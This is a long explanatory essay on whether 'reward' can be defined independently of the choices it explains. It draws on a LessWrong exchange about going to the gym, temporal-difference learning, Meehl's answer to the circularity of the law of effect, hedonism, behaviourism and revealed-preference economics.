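# Can Reward Be Defined Independently of Choice?

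## What it means to say that something was more rewarding

In psychology, neuroscience, economics and computer science, reward means the good that an action brings to whoever takes it, and researchers use it to explain both learning and choice. A rat learns to press a lever because food follows, and a chess program improves because it receives a point for winning. People often explain everyday behavior in a similar way, saying that someone did something because it was more rewarding at that moment than the alternative.

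When someone explains a choice by saying that the chosen option was more rewarding, the choice itself is often the only evidence. If "more rewarding" just means "chosen", then "she chose it because it was more rewarding" means "she chose it because she chose it". This claim is vacuous because it is true by definition, so no observation could count against it. To avoid this, researchers have to define and measure reward independently of the choices it is supposed to explain, and it is not obvious that they can.

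### A trip to the gym

An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows the problem in an ordinary setting. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the brain and AI safety, had argued that the same mechanisms produce noble and base motives, and that noble plans tend to grow more appealing as a person dwells on them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was sceptical. Alexander found the thought of a warm bed very pleasant, but the thought of the gym came with an "ugh".

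Byrnes asked Alexander to suppose that bed really is more pleasant and that he goes to the gym anyway. People don't do unpleasant things for no reason, Byrnes said, so something about going must have appealed to Alexander. Since the exercise itself didn't, "the only explanation" was that the thought of having exercised must have been so much more attractive than the thought of having stayed home that it made up for the discomfort.

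Alexander's report supports only part of this, namely that bed is pleasanter. We infer the strength of the thought of having exercised from the choice alone. Had Alexander stayed in bed, we would have concluded by the same reasoning that the thought was too weak. By this reasoning, whichever option Alexander chooses is the more rewarding one.

It is reasonable to infer a hidden cause from its effect. Doctors infer an infection from a fever, but they can then check with a swab. The reasoning becomes circular when someone infers the appeal from the trip and then uses that appeal to explain the trip, knowing nothing else about it. The exchange did contain one piece of evidence that did not come from the choice, Alexander's "ugh", but Byrnes had a way to accommodate it. If the motive was really dread of feeling like a slob, one could call the thought of having exercised "much less unappealing"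 instead of more appealing. That is a sensible remark about motives, but it also means that the bad feeling could not count against the conclusion.

Further down the thread, Byrnes said more explicitly that if Alice does something for a friendship when she could have relieved a mild hunger, then her desire for friendship was more powerful at that moment. This is fine as a definition of "more powerful", but then calling the desire more powerful only restates that she acted on it.

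Byrnes offers a theory of the brain as well as a definition. In this theory, the brainstem scores each thought, and tiredness lowers the score of any plan that takes exertion or concentration. So people should go to the gym less after a bad night's sleep, and an observer can measure sleep without looking at gym attendance.

### Winning in the moment

The inference is part of a popular view of motivation, in which the brain always takes whichever option wins at that moment. *Motivation*, an essay on the same forum, gives a careful version of this view. A body can do roughly one thing at a time, so urges compete in real time. If someone decides at 11 a.m. to work at 2 p.m., the urge to work must still beat the urge to do something else when 2 p.m. comes.

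The model has practical implications that are easy to test. Keeping no cookies in the house should help people avoid eating them, and putting a delay on distracting websites should reduce visits. The promise of a cake for running on 90 of the next 100 days can't be relied on, because such a distant reward has little influence when someone is deciding whether to run. If delays made no difference to how often people visited the websites, that would count against the model.

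The same essay distinguishes four things that "I am motivated to do X" might mean. The person might prefer a world in which they have done X, believe that X would bring about something they want, sometimes feel an urge to do X, or have an urge to do X that prevails over competing urges often enough for them to make real progress. The essay counts only people in the last condition as truly motivated. But that condition includes success by definition, so telling someone who never exercises that they lack "true" motivation mostly repeats that they never exercise. By contrast, one can ask people about their preferences, beliefs and urges before seeing what they do.

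An appendix describes willpower as a limited ability to override the motivation system and do X even though the urge to do Y is stronger. This is probably more realistic than saying that the strongest urge always wins, but it makes the model harder to disprove. If someone goes to the gym, the urge to exercise may have been stronger, or willpower may have overruled the urge to stay in bed. Staying in bed could mean that willpower ran short. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know the strength of the urges and the supply of willpower before the person chose.

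### Five things called reward

Some of the trouble comes from the word "reward" itself. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention*, a review of brain research, attributes some historical confusion to how common the word is, and divides reward into pleasure, reinforcement and motivation. Separating five senses helps with the question of circularity, because some are more closely tied to choice than others.

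A reward can be an object or event, such as food, money or praise, or it can be a feeling. The review *Reward processing differences in autism* gives both senses, the good experience and the things likely to cause it. Objects are easy to observe, but people's desire for the same object can change. Hardly anyone wants a slice of cake after a large dinner, for example. Feelings are harder to observe, but they can be inferred from evidence other than choices. People can report them, and *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes experiments that gauged an animal's pleasure from its immediate reactions to a taste.

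A *reinforcer* is an event that makes the behaviour it follows more likely in future. Many writers treat "reward" and "reinforcement" as synonyms. *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* warns against this, because a reward draws an animal towards it, while reinforcement is the increase in responding. *Orquestic regulation of neurotransmitters on reward-seeking behavior* first defines rewards as whatever we will work to acquire, and a paragraph later as whatever makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did, without noting the difference. If a tourist queues for two hours to try a famous dish, hates it and never goes back, the dish was a reward by the first definition but not by the second.

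"Reward" can also mean the *reward signal*, a physical quantity in a brain or program that drives learning when something better or worse happens. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, eating a pizza triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza. The signal doesn't have to feel good to count as a reward in this sense.

The last meaning is a *number inferred from choices*. Economists call this number utility, and assign it to options so that the chosen option always has the highest value. They call the underlying preference a revealed preference because choices are the only evidence for it. Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, contrasts two views of such numbers. Neoclassical economists hold that people choose *as if* they were maximising an inner value. Neuroeconomists, who study choice and the brain together,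 hold that the brain really does assign values to the options and compares them on a common scale. The second view is a claim about the brain, so it could turn out to be false.

In the utility sense, the gym was more rewarding than bed because Alexander went, and no other fact could change that. By his own account, though, it felt less rewarding. Someone who says "it must have been more rewarding" can be certain only because the claim is true by definition in the utility sense, while the listener takes it as a claim about how Alexander felt.

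The word "reward" covers even more if people can make their own rewards. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has proposed that much reward is available at will, and that people can find it in collections, faiths, theories and even delusions. If so, every choice will have a candidate reward. But Ainslie also says these rewards should depend on appetite. A collector who has just spent all day at an auction should, presumably, find one more stamp less exciting. That prediction could be wrong, so the word does not cover every possible result.

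### How a program learns from reward

The most exact account of reward comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how programs learn by trial and error. At each step, the program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns this number to each situation or action. The *policy* is the rule that determines which action the program takes in each situation. *Value* is the total future reward the program predicts from a situation or action.

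An action's reward and its value can be completely different. In an example from Haas, drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has high value because it leads to coffee. The philosopher Paul de Font Reaulx, in drawing a parallel with human motivation, points out that the program typically uses value to decide what to do at a given moment.

Programs have to learn their values. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard rule:

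V(now) ← V(now) + η × [r + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is the value of the situation the program is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it is entering. The learning rate η sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the part in brackets becomes

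error = r + V(next) − V(now).

The *prediction error* is the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the program predicted, including any change in the reward it predicts for later. Counting that change lets the program learn before the final result is known. Haas explains this with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday a 60% chance. The forecaster can lower Monday's estimate without waiting for Saturday.

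The formula can be applied to the gym example with invented numbers. Exercising brings a reward of −2, and the satisfaction afterwards brings +5. Staying in bed brings +1 and nothing more, and the learner already knows this, so bed has a value of 1. The values of setting out for the gym and of having exercised both start at 0. The learning rate is one half, and a friend makes the learner go on the first four mornings.

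On the first morning, the error on exercising is −2 + 0 − 0 = −2, so the value of setting out falls to −1. The satisfaction afterward produces an error of 5 + 0 − 0 = 5, which raises the value of having exercised to 2.5. On the second morning, exercising is just as unpleasant, but it now leads to a situation with a value of 2.5, so the error is −2 + 2.5 − (−1) = 1.5.

| Morning | Error on exercising | New value of setting out | Error on satisfaction | New value of having exercised |
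|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 4.69 |

After the fourth morning, the value of setting out is higher than the value of staying in bed, so a policy that picks the higher value now selects setting out even without the friend. With more mornings, the value of setting out settles at 3, the sum of the two rewards.

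But if the friend had given up after the first morning, the learner would have compared −1 with 1 and stayed in bed, even though the gym brings a total reward of 3 and bed brings 1. The claim "it chose bed because bed was more rewarding" would then have been false. Anyone could have shown this by reading the reward function, which the designer wrote before the program ran.

Animals don't come with a written reward function. Haas describes what the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. No outside authority gives an animal points for its actions, as a video game does for a player. When an animal eats an apple, it senses the taste, but its own brain has to work out what that taste is worth. Researchers therefore have to discover an animal's reward function, and the most tempting way is to infer it from the animal's choices.

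### What "in the moment" can mean

The invented numbers also show that the popular model is ambiguous. "More rewarding in the moment" may refer to reward felt now, in which case bed has a value of 1 and the gym −2. Or it may refer to the reward the person now expects, in which case the gym has a value of 3 and bed 1. Rolls's theory of emotion, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, makes a similar distinction. In this theory, motivation is the state of an animal that anticipates a reward and works for it, and emotion is the state that follows when the reward comes or fails to come.

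One claim about Alexander's morning is that people always do what feels best now. Another is that they do what they expect to be most rewarding. If the first were true, nobody who finds bed more pleasant would go to the gym. Plenty of people do, so the claim is false unless they are all misreporting how they feel. Their going is consistent with the second claim, but doesn't test it unless somebody finds out what they expected by some means other than seeing them go. The expectation might also be mistaken. A person can go to the gym expecting to feel good and then not feel good, in which case the gym was less rewarding than bed even though they expected it to be more rewarding.

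"The thought was appealing" is ambiguous between these claims. It may mean that thinking of the finished workout feels good at seven in the morning, but that is a claim about present feeling, and Alexander's "ugh" counts against it. Byrnes probably didn't mean that, since he allowed that a plan can score highly in the brain while feeling unpleasant. Alexander also raised the case of an itch during meditation. The urge to scratch is strong, and resisting it doesn't feel like thinking up attractive reasons to keep still. If the meditator does keep still, felt reward is a poor explanation. Expected reward might be a better one, but keeping still isn't enough to establish it.

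### When a reward claim has content

A claim that one option was more rewarding than another has content if the reward can be measured without using the choice being explained, and the measurement predicts other choices in a way that could turn out false. A claim that the reward *caused* the choice also requires that the choice should change when an experimenter changes only the measured quantity.

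The gym claim could meet this standard. Each night for a month, the gym-goer could rate how good they expect to feel at noon the next day if they exercise and if they don't. If the gap between the two ratings is no wider before the mornings they go than before the mornings they stay in bed, the explanation fails. Even if the gap predicts the visits, it may not cause them, since a person who already expects to go may adjust the ratings to match. Suppose the ratings seem to depend on friends seeing each visit in a shared log. An experimenter could switch off the log on randomly chosen days, announce this the night before, and check that the ratings drop. If the ratings drop but attendance doesn't, the expected feeling probably wasn't causing the visits.

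The measurement of reward may draw on choices, as long as they are different from the choices it is used to explain. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a related answer to the charge of circularity in 1950, using what strengthens one behaviour to predict what will strengthen another. Haas describes a standard procedure in neuroeconomics in which participants choose between offers. Researchers work out from those choices how much each offer is worth to the participants, then compare these values with brain signals. Researchers have used such choices to measure how much less a sum of money is worth to people when it comes with a mentally demanding task. The procedure would be circular only if researchers used the values to explain the same choices they were calculated from.

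Experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, give an example of the causal test. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reviews studies in which researchers artificially excited dopamine-releasing neurons whenever a monkey picked a particular option. The monkeys came to prefer that option. The researchers controlled the excitation directly, so they didn't have to infer it from the monkeys' preference. The result is good evidence that the excitation acts as a reinforcer, but it doesn't show whether the monkeys enjoyed it.

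## The logical answer to the charge of circularity

Long before researchers could excite dopamine neurons, psychologists argued about whether it is circular to say that animals learn from rewards. They were debating the law of effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike had stated early in the twentieth century. According to the law, when an animal tries several responses in the same situation, those that promptly lead to satisfaction become more likely when the situation recurs, and those that lead to discomfort become less likely. A cat that escapes from a box by pulling a loop, and finds fish outside, should pull the loop sooner next time.

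Thorndike did not want satisfaction to mean a feeling, so he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, showed how easily a critic could reword this to say that the animal does what it does because it does it. Postman thought the rewording "probably not entirely fair", but he pressed a more careful version of the objection. Experimenters can usually find out whether something satisfies an animal only by seeing whether the animal learns from it. If they found out that way, they can't then explain the learning by saying that the thing was satisfying.

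Some of Thorndike's own experiments gave grounds for the charge of circularity. In many of them, people guessed at arbitrary answers and the experimenter said "Right" or "Wrong". Thorndike assumed that "Right" was satisfying and "Wrong" annoying, although a person might not care and might treat "Wrong" only as a hint to guess something else. His group also found that people repeated a response more often after a meaningless click than after "Wrong". The obvious conclusion was that "Wrong" had weakened the response, but Thorndike had come to believe that punishment doesn't weaken responses. He and his colleagues therefore suggested that people had taken the click as a reward. Postman thought this came close to begging the question.

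Thorndike later proposed that satisfying events trigger an "O.K. reaction", an unknown reaction in the neurons that strengthens whatever the animal has just done. Nobody could measure this reaction, so the only evidence that it had occurred was that the animal had learned. Postman concluded that without pleasure or relief from tension, the law of effect reduces to the truism that what follows a response somehow influences later responses. Including them in the law avoids the truism, but then someone has to measure them separately from the learning.

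The psychologist Ernest Hilgard defended Thorndike by pointing out that Thorndike's definition of reward is about what an animal seeks and keeps, while his law is about what it learns. These are different behaviours, since a cat might eat the fish eagerly every day and never get any faster at pulling the loop. Hilgard was right, and the distinction is enough to make the law falsifiable. But many psychologists had stopped defining reinforcers by what animals seek and instead defined them by their effect on learning. Hilgard's defence does not work for that definition.

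### Two kinds of circularity

Meehl addressed this harder case in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*. He first distinguished two meanings of "circular". A definition is circular if it explains a word using other words whose own definitions depend on it, while a proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion.

The definition "a reinforcer is a stimulus that strengthens the response just before it" is not circular, because anyone can count how often a rat presses a lever without having heard of reinforcement. Meehl also knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law by assuming it. Psychologists on both sides were running experiments to find out whether it was true, which suggests they did not think it was true by definition.

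Meehl admitted that this leaves people uneasy. Something always follows a response, if only the sensation of the animal's own muscles moving. So whenever a response grows stronger, a psychologist can call whatever followed it the reinforcer, and it seems that the law could never fail.

One way to avoid the circularity would be to define reinforcers without mentioning learning. Meehl considered defining them by feelings and dismissed the idea, in his own words, "rather dogmatically". Such a definition would leave out other animals and people's unconscious motives. Defining reinforcers by their physical properties also looked hopeless, because food, water and darkness have no obvious property in common. Even if they had one, psychologists would have to find it by examining things they had already identified as reinforcers in some other way.

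The most developed alternative came from Clark Hull, who held that reinforcement happens when a bodily need diminishes. But nobody could say which events in the nervous system make up even a simple need such as hunger, and psychologists had already stopped equating hunger with stomach contractions. Rats will also press a lever to turn off a light, and it is hard to say what need that meets. So Meehl returned to defining reinforcers by their effect on behaviour, and tried to show that a real law was still possible.

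### The Martian and the sunflower seeds

Meehl imagined a clever Martian, who has never felt satisfaction, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian wonders whether some consequence of turning right is responsible, and lists them all. The rat ends up nearer a green wall, twists its body to the right, enters a box with knots in the wood, gets closer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

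The Martian varies these things one by one with more rats. Changing the wall or the direction of the maze makes no difference, but without the seeds the rats develop no preference. On some days they develop no preference even with the seeds. They also tend not to eat the seeds on those days, and the best predictor of both is how long they have gone without food.

The Martian can now say that if a rat hasn't eaten for 23 hours, and right turns in this maze lead to sunflower seeds, the rat will turn right more often. Meehl calls this a situational law. It could have been false, and the same claim about green walls is false. The definition of "reinforcer" comes only after such a law has been stated. A reinforcer is anything that does what the seeds do in a law of this kind. This definition, like a definition of "unicorn", doesn't establish whether any exist.

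Next the Martian tries the seeds on other behaviours that rats can learn, and finds that the seeds also strengthen pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles. That makes the seeds a *trans-situational reinforcer*, one that strengthens any behaviour the animal can learn. "Can learn" needs its own definition, because otherwise the Martian could explain every failure by saying that rats can't learn the behaviour. Meehl counts a behaviour as learnable if experience of any sort has been shown to strengthen it, a definition that doesn't depend on the idea of a reinforcer.

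After trying water, other foods and so on, the Martian generalises twice. The *Weak Law of Effect* is that all reinforcers are trans-situational. The *Strong Law of Effect* is that an animal never learns to do something more often without a trans-situational reinforcer. Each claim leading to the Strong Law could turn out to be false.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Seeds strengthen right turns in this maze (situational law) | Hungry rats keep finding seeds on the right and develop no preference |
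| Seeds strengthen everything a rat can learn (trans-situational law) | Rats learn to pull a chain for water but never for seeds, however hungry they are |
| All reinforcers are like this (Weak Law) | Some event strengthens one behaviour but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn |
| Learning always needs such a reinforcer (Strong Law) | An animal learns when none was present, or learns just as well after the experimenter takes it away |

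The situational law alone answers the charge of circularity. The Weak Law adds the power to predict. If a rat learns to press a lever for a new kind of biscuit, the Weak Law implies that it will also learn to pull a chain for one. Meehl remarked that when an animal fails to learn for food, experimenters look for a fault in the apparatus or the task, and hardly ever in the food, because they have seen food work so often.

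### Bacteria, springs and forces

Given these laws, "the rat learned because of the seeds" means that seeds followed the response, that seeds are known to strengthen behaviour in rats, and that this rat would not have learned without them. It is therefore no longer equivalent to "the rat learned because it learned". Meehl compared it to saying that a patient has certain symptoms because of the Koch bacillus, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. A doctor can say this without knowing how the bacillus does its damage, and can still be wrong, because the patient may not have it. Similarly, someone who asks why a door keeps closing may be told that it has a spring on the other side. This isn't a deep explanation, but the person can check it by looking behind the door.

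Meehl's comparison with physics is more revealing. Physicists can define force as whatever accelerates a mass, using the equation F = ma. Suppose glasses float off a table at a séance, and a physicist has ruled out trickery. Meehl thought the physicist would conclude that an unknown force was at work, not that the glasses had moved without one. By this definition, no observation could show that something accelerated without a force. But we can't learn from the definition where forces will occur. Oersted needed an experiment to show that an electric current moves a compass needle.

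Psychologists make discoveries of this sort too. Meehl's colleague Wilse Webb had found, in preliminary experiments, that the click of an empty food dispenser could act as a reinforcer for rats that had never had the chance to connect the click with food. *The Differential Impact of a Response's Effectiveness and its Monetary Value* describes similar findings in people, who respond faster, and to some degree more often, when their response merely produces a trivial change they can perceive. The researchers tested whether this change motivates people in the same way as money does, rather than assuming that it must have become valuable to them, and they cite earlier evidence that the two work in somewhat different ways.

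### What the reply rescues

Meehl's reply works for "food reinforces", but his two laws are less secure. He noted that one could probably never teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room, put it in a box and come back for a food reward. This looks like an exception to the Weak Law, since the cat can learn to carry things and food is a reinforcer. Meehl's explanation, that the urge to eat the liver interferes, is plausible, and one could test it by giving the cat something inedible to carry. But an experimenter who blamed every failure on an interfering urge, without checking, would make the Weak Law as empty as its critics said.

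Meehl didn't think a few exceptions would matter much if psychologists could say what the exceptions had in common. The best-known problem came later, when David Premack found that the same activity can reinforce one behaviour and not another.

The Strong Law is harder to test. In experiments on latent learning, rats explore a maze with no food in it and seem to learn little. When food appears, their errors drop sharply, which suggests that they had been learning the layout without a reinforcer. Meehl pointed out, however, that the drop in errors did come after a reinforcer. A defender of the law could add that weak reinforcers during the exploration had prepared the rats to learn faster. Meehl conceded that as long as the law doesn't specify amounts and times, it would be difficult to design an experiment that refuted it.

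Meehl also considered a rat that comes to prefer turning right although no outside consequence explains why. Perhaps turning right is itself reinforcing for this species. Meehl thought this explanation could be tested in principle, even though it sounds like a last resort. An experimenter could block the sensations that come from turning and see whether the preference still develops, or produce those sensations artificially whenever the rat lifts a paw and see whether it lifts the paw more often.

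Meehl's argument gives much less support to "Whatever she did was more rewarding". Unlike "Food reinforces", this claim doesn't name anything that an experimenter can supply or withhold. It is closer to saying that some force or other must have lifted the glasses. It also makes a comparison, which the Weak Law doesn't. Meehl required only that a reinforcer strengthen each behaviour to some extent, because he expected the amount to vary between behaviours. So even if exercise and sleep are both reinforcers, his laws don't imply which one a person will choose on a given morning. The laws also concern behaviour that becomes more frequent. If a woman goes to the gym once and never returns, there is no increase for a reinforcer to explain.

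Making the claim more specific can remove the circularity. Suppose a woman says she keeps going to the gym on Thursdays because her friends have coffee afterwards. If the coffee is a trans-situational reinforcer, she should also attend an evening class more regularly when the same friends have coffee after it. If she still skips the class, that counts against the explanation, unless there is independent evidence that something else keeps her away. It also counts against the explanation if she goes to the gym just as often after the friends move away.

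### Does everyone always pursue pleasure?

Psychological hedonism holds that everyone always seeks pleasure or avoids pain. Postman calls it an immediate ancestor of the law of effect, but the law of effect is about what followed an action in the past, whereas hedonism is about what a person is seeking now. Someone may keep going to a café where they once had good times, although they no longer expect to enjoy it. The law of effect allows for this, but a hedonist has to find some other pleasure that the person is seeking.

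Critics of hedonism often cite masochists, who seek out pain, but this counterexample is weaker than it looks. If a masochist says that he enjoys the pain, he is pursuing pleasure, and the hedonist need only accept that a sensation can be painful and enjoyable at once. The masochist's report is evidence of pleasure that is independent of his choice. A harder case would be someone who seeks pain, says that it brings him neither enjoyment nor relief, and shows no other sign of either. If the hedonist insists that this person must get some pleasure from the pain because he wouldn't seek it otherwise, hedonism has become vacuous.

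Cases where a person's own pleasure conflicts with what they seem to care about are more informative. Imagine a dying father who can either leave his children well off but believe they are poor, or leave them poor but believe they are well off. Either way, he will forget that he made the choice. If he only wants peace of mind, he should leave them poor. Suppose he leaves them well off. The hedonist might say that he couldn't bear a moment's guilt while choosing. That may be true, and it can be tested, because it implies that fathers who expect to feel no guilt should leave their children poor. The explanation is vacuous only if the hedonist would cite some other pleasure if those fathers also left their children well off.

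The claim that every action has a cause is much weaker than the claim that every action is caused by the prospect of pleasure or pain. A sneeze, for example, has a cause, but it isn't the prospect of pleasure or pain. Likewise, one can believe that the brain obeys the laws of physics without believing that it always pursues pleasure. Some hedonists confuse the two claims when they say that only an action without a cause could refute them, and that there are no such actions.

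Finding that pleasure accompanies every successful action wouldn't prove hedonism either. Postman reports an objection by the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought that hedonists mistake a by-product for a cause. People usually feel pleasure when they succeed, but the pleasure might only be a sign of success and do nothing to make them repeat the action. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the pleasure but not the success, and see whether people still learned. Postman knew of no decisive experiment on complex human learning, and thought that one's view of hedonism was, for the time being, a matter of philosophical preference.

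### Reinforcement as description

B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviourist of the period, thought the charge of circularity needed almost no answer. Experimenters find that some stimuli strengthen behaviour and others don't, and they call the ones that do "reinforcing". In 1950 he wrote that "the law of effect is no theory" and that it only specifies a procedure for making a response more or less probable (*Cumulative Record. Chapter 7*, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022).

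On this view, calling food a reinforcer is like calling petrol flammable, which tells people what to expect if they light it but doesn't explain why it burns. The view avoids circularity because it doesn't try to explain why food reinforces behaviour. It also doesn't support the idea that the gym must have been more rewarding this morning, because Skinner's procedure has nothing to do with how options compare in a person's mind. A follower of Skinner would ask what happened after the person's earlier visits to the gym.

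Some later behaviourists even doubt that reinforcers strengthen responses. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* warns that talk of "response strength" can lead to circular reasoning. As with Alice's "more powerful" desire for friendship, the behaviour may be the only evidence of the strength that is supposed to explain it.

The same article discusses an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which a pigeon that had earned a reward in one place had to go to a different place to earn the next. The pigeons increasingly switched places after a reward. If a reward strengthens the response just before it, they should have responded more in the same place instead. The reward seems to have signalled where to go next, and an experiment on children by Cowie and colleagues gave similar results. A defender of strengthening could say that the reward strengthened "switching"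 and not "responding here". That may be correct, but it is a prediction only if the defender decides what counts as the response before seeing the results. Meehl had warned that "response" was very difficult to define.

Some researchers have tried to define these terms independently. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* compares behaviour to a moving object, with an animal's response rate as the velocity and the resistance of its responding to disruption as the mass. The rate depends mainly on how the reinforcer is related to the response, and the resistance mainly on how the reinforcer is related to the surroundings. If two pigeons peck equally fast but only one keeps pecking when an experimenter disturbs them both, that difference is evidence about strength that the pecking rate didn't provide.

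*Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* looks to evolution instead. It treats a reinforcer as something that predicts evolutionary fitness, roughly an animal's success in surviving and reproducing. In simplified notation, its version of the law of effect is

change in behaviour = β × Cov(behaviour, reinforcer) + δ.

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the reinforcer tends to be more plentiful when the animal does more of the behaviour. β is the slope of the line relating fitness to the reinforcer, and δ covers every influence on the change other than this kind of selection. If food improves fitness and comes mostly after lever presses, the animal should press more. In principle, a biologist could estimate β from how animals survive and breed, without looking at lever presses. But δ has to be limited in some way, because if it can take any value, the equation will fit whatever the animal does.

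### Motives as black boxes

The dispute has returned, now about human motives. Psychologists often explain why people explore, practise and solve puzzles by saying that they have a "need for competence", a basic motivation to feel mastery and success. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, object that this treats the motive as a black box that produces behaviour in some unknown way. If motivated behaviour needs an inner source of motivation to explain it, that source needs explaining too, and the explanations may never end. They also worry that a motive can seem to explain so much that researchers stop asking how it works.

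Murayama and Jach deny that a need for competence causes behaviour such as puzzle-solving, but they say they are not objecting to circularity. Someone who infers the need from puzzle-solving can go on to predict other kinds of behaviour, such as exploring, and the prediction may fail. This is close to Meehl's argument about trying sunflower seeds on a new task.

As an alternative, they describe a program that seeks information. The program detects a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill the gap, and looks for the information if the estimate is high enough. Finding the information raises the value of similar information in future. It also reveals new gaps, so the program keeps searching. An observer might say the program has a need for competence, although no part of it represents one.

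Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, replies that a cause can be real before anyone knows its mechanism. Biologists inferred genes, and physicists protons, from the inputs and outputs of a system. He uses a common test of causation, on which A causes B if changing A is an effective way of changing B. Changing how thirsty people are changes how much they drink, so thirst is a cause of drinking, whatever the details in the brain. If a lower-level explanation removed a motive's causal power, then by the same reasoning computations would lose theirs to neurons, and neurons would lose theirs to subatomic particles. Scarantino does have doubts about the need for competence, but for a different reason. He thinks it lumps together things as different as a student considering degree courses and a rat exploring a maze.

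In their response, Murayama and Jach say that experiments on broad motives rarely show as much as Scarantino thinks. Suppose researchers train teachers to give pupils more choice, and the pupils work harder. The training caused the improvement, but not necessarily by satisfying a "need for autonomy". The teachers may also have become friendlier or explained things better.

Scarantino is right that ignorance of the mechanism is no objection, and Meehl's example of the bacillus makes the same point. But thirst is an easy case because researchers know its causes as well as its effects. They can withhold water or give someone salty food, and then predict how much the person will drink. Someone who infers reward from a choice alone knows only the effect.

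Murayama and Jach's own program doesn't remove this difficulty, since it seeks whatever information it finds rewarding. They acknowledge that one could call this a "motivation to seek rewarding information", and that the next step is to find out what makes information rewarding. It might be novelty, for example, or the reduction of uncertainty, which lead to different predictions. If people are offered a box they have never opened, with a reliable label listing its contents, those who value novelty should still want to open it, while those who value only the reduction of uncertainty should leave it shut.

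## What choices alone can and cannot show

Economists faced the charge of circularity too, and many stopped claiming that utility explains choice in response. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the change. In the classical models, people prefer something in particular, such as outcomes that give them more pleasure, and choose accordingly. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed from the 1930s, the economist starts from people's choices and treats preference as a formal summary of them.

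Irving Fisher wrote that each man acts as he desires, and a critic named Sweezy made the usual objection that this is circular. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* replies that human action is by nature motivated by desires, so we can infer a person's particular desires from what they do. This argument may show that a woman who walks to the gym wants something that going there will bring, but not that she wants it more than sleep.

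Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict form of revealed preference in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011). In their view, saying that people maximise utility only describes how they choose, so discoveries about the brain can't refute an economic model. Like Skinner, they avoid circularity by not offering an explanation.

### When no utility function fits

There may be no reward function that even summarizes a person's choices. *Rational choice*, a philosophical essay, gives the example of someone who accepts extra pain for extra money only if the cube root of the extra dollars is at least as large as the extra units of pain. The three options are nothing, $2 with one unit of pain, and $4 with two units. This person would choose the second over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third. No reward function can match all three choices, because it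 would have to give the first option both a lower and a higher reward than the third.

| Choice between | Cube root of extra dollars | Extra pain | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing and $2 | 1.26 | 1 | $2 |
| $2 and $4 | 1.26 | 1 | $4 |
| Nothing and $4 | 1.59 | 2 | Nothing |

A utility function would have to give $2 a higher number than getting nothing, $4 a higher number than $2, and getting nothing a higher number than $4. The number for getting nothing would then be higher than itself, which is impossible. So these choices don't maximise any utility function, and we can tell this from the choices alone.

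Checking whether choices are consistent is a weak test when there are few options. A person who chooses from each pair by tossing a coin can produce eight patterns among three options, and only two of them are cycles, so the coin-tosser looks like a utility maximiser three times out of four. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and the chance of a consistent ranking falls to about one in ten million. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean have stated consistency conditions of this general kind for a brain signal, and other researchers have fitted utilities to the choices of language models.

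Passing the test doesn't show that someone is pursuing reward. A person who always picks whatever comes first in the alphabet will take an apple over a banana and a banana over a cherry, and will never choose in a cycle. A utility of 3 for apples, 2 for bananas and 1 for cherries fits these choices, but the person may not enjoy apples. Offering an apricot or a banana would be more informative than offering the same fruits again, because the person choosing alphabetically would take the apricot, while someone who likes apples best might prefer the banana.

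Failing the test doesn't show that choices follow no rule either, since the cube-root rule predicts the whole cycle. *Rational choice* argues that such a person may be rational. It counts someone as irrational only if some series of choices could leave them with a result they would not have picked from all the possible results at the start. For example, a guest might always take two glasses of wine over one, but want exactly one when all amounts are on offer. If the host offers one glass and then a second, a guest who accepts the first will also accept the second, so they will end up with no wine or two glasses instead of the one they wanted. This standard rules out some patterns of choice without assuming that anyone maximises a utility.

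### How redescription removes the refutation

The argument from the cycle assumes that "nothing" is the same option in the first choice as in the third. Someone defending the claim could deny this. Perhaps turning down $4 feels virtuous, so "nothing, having refused $4" is better than plain "nothing". If we describe every option by what the person would give up by taking it, the three choices involve six different options. We can then give each option the person took a utility of 1 and each option they left a utility of 0. This removes the cycle, and the same method would work for any other choices the person might have made.

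Some redescriptions are reasonable, though. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket, but takes nothing when only one is left. Someone looking only at the fruit would say that the guest preferred an apple to nothing and then nothing to an apple. But the guest is being polite, and taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two.

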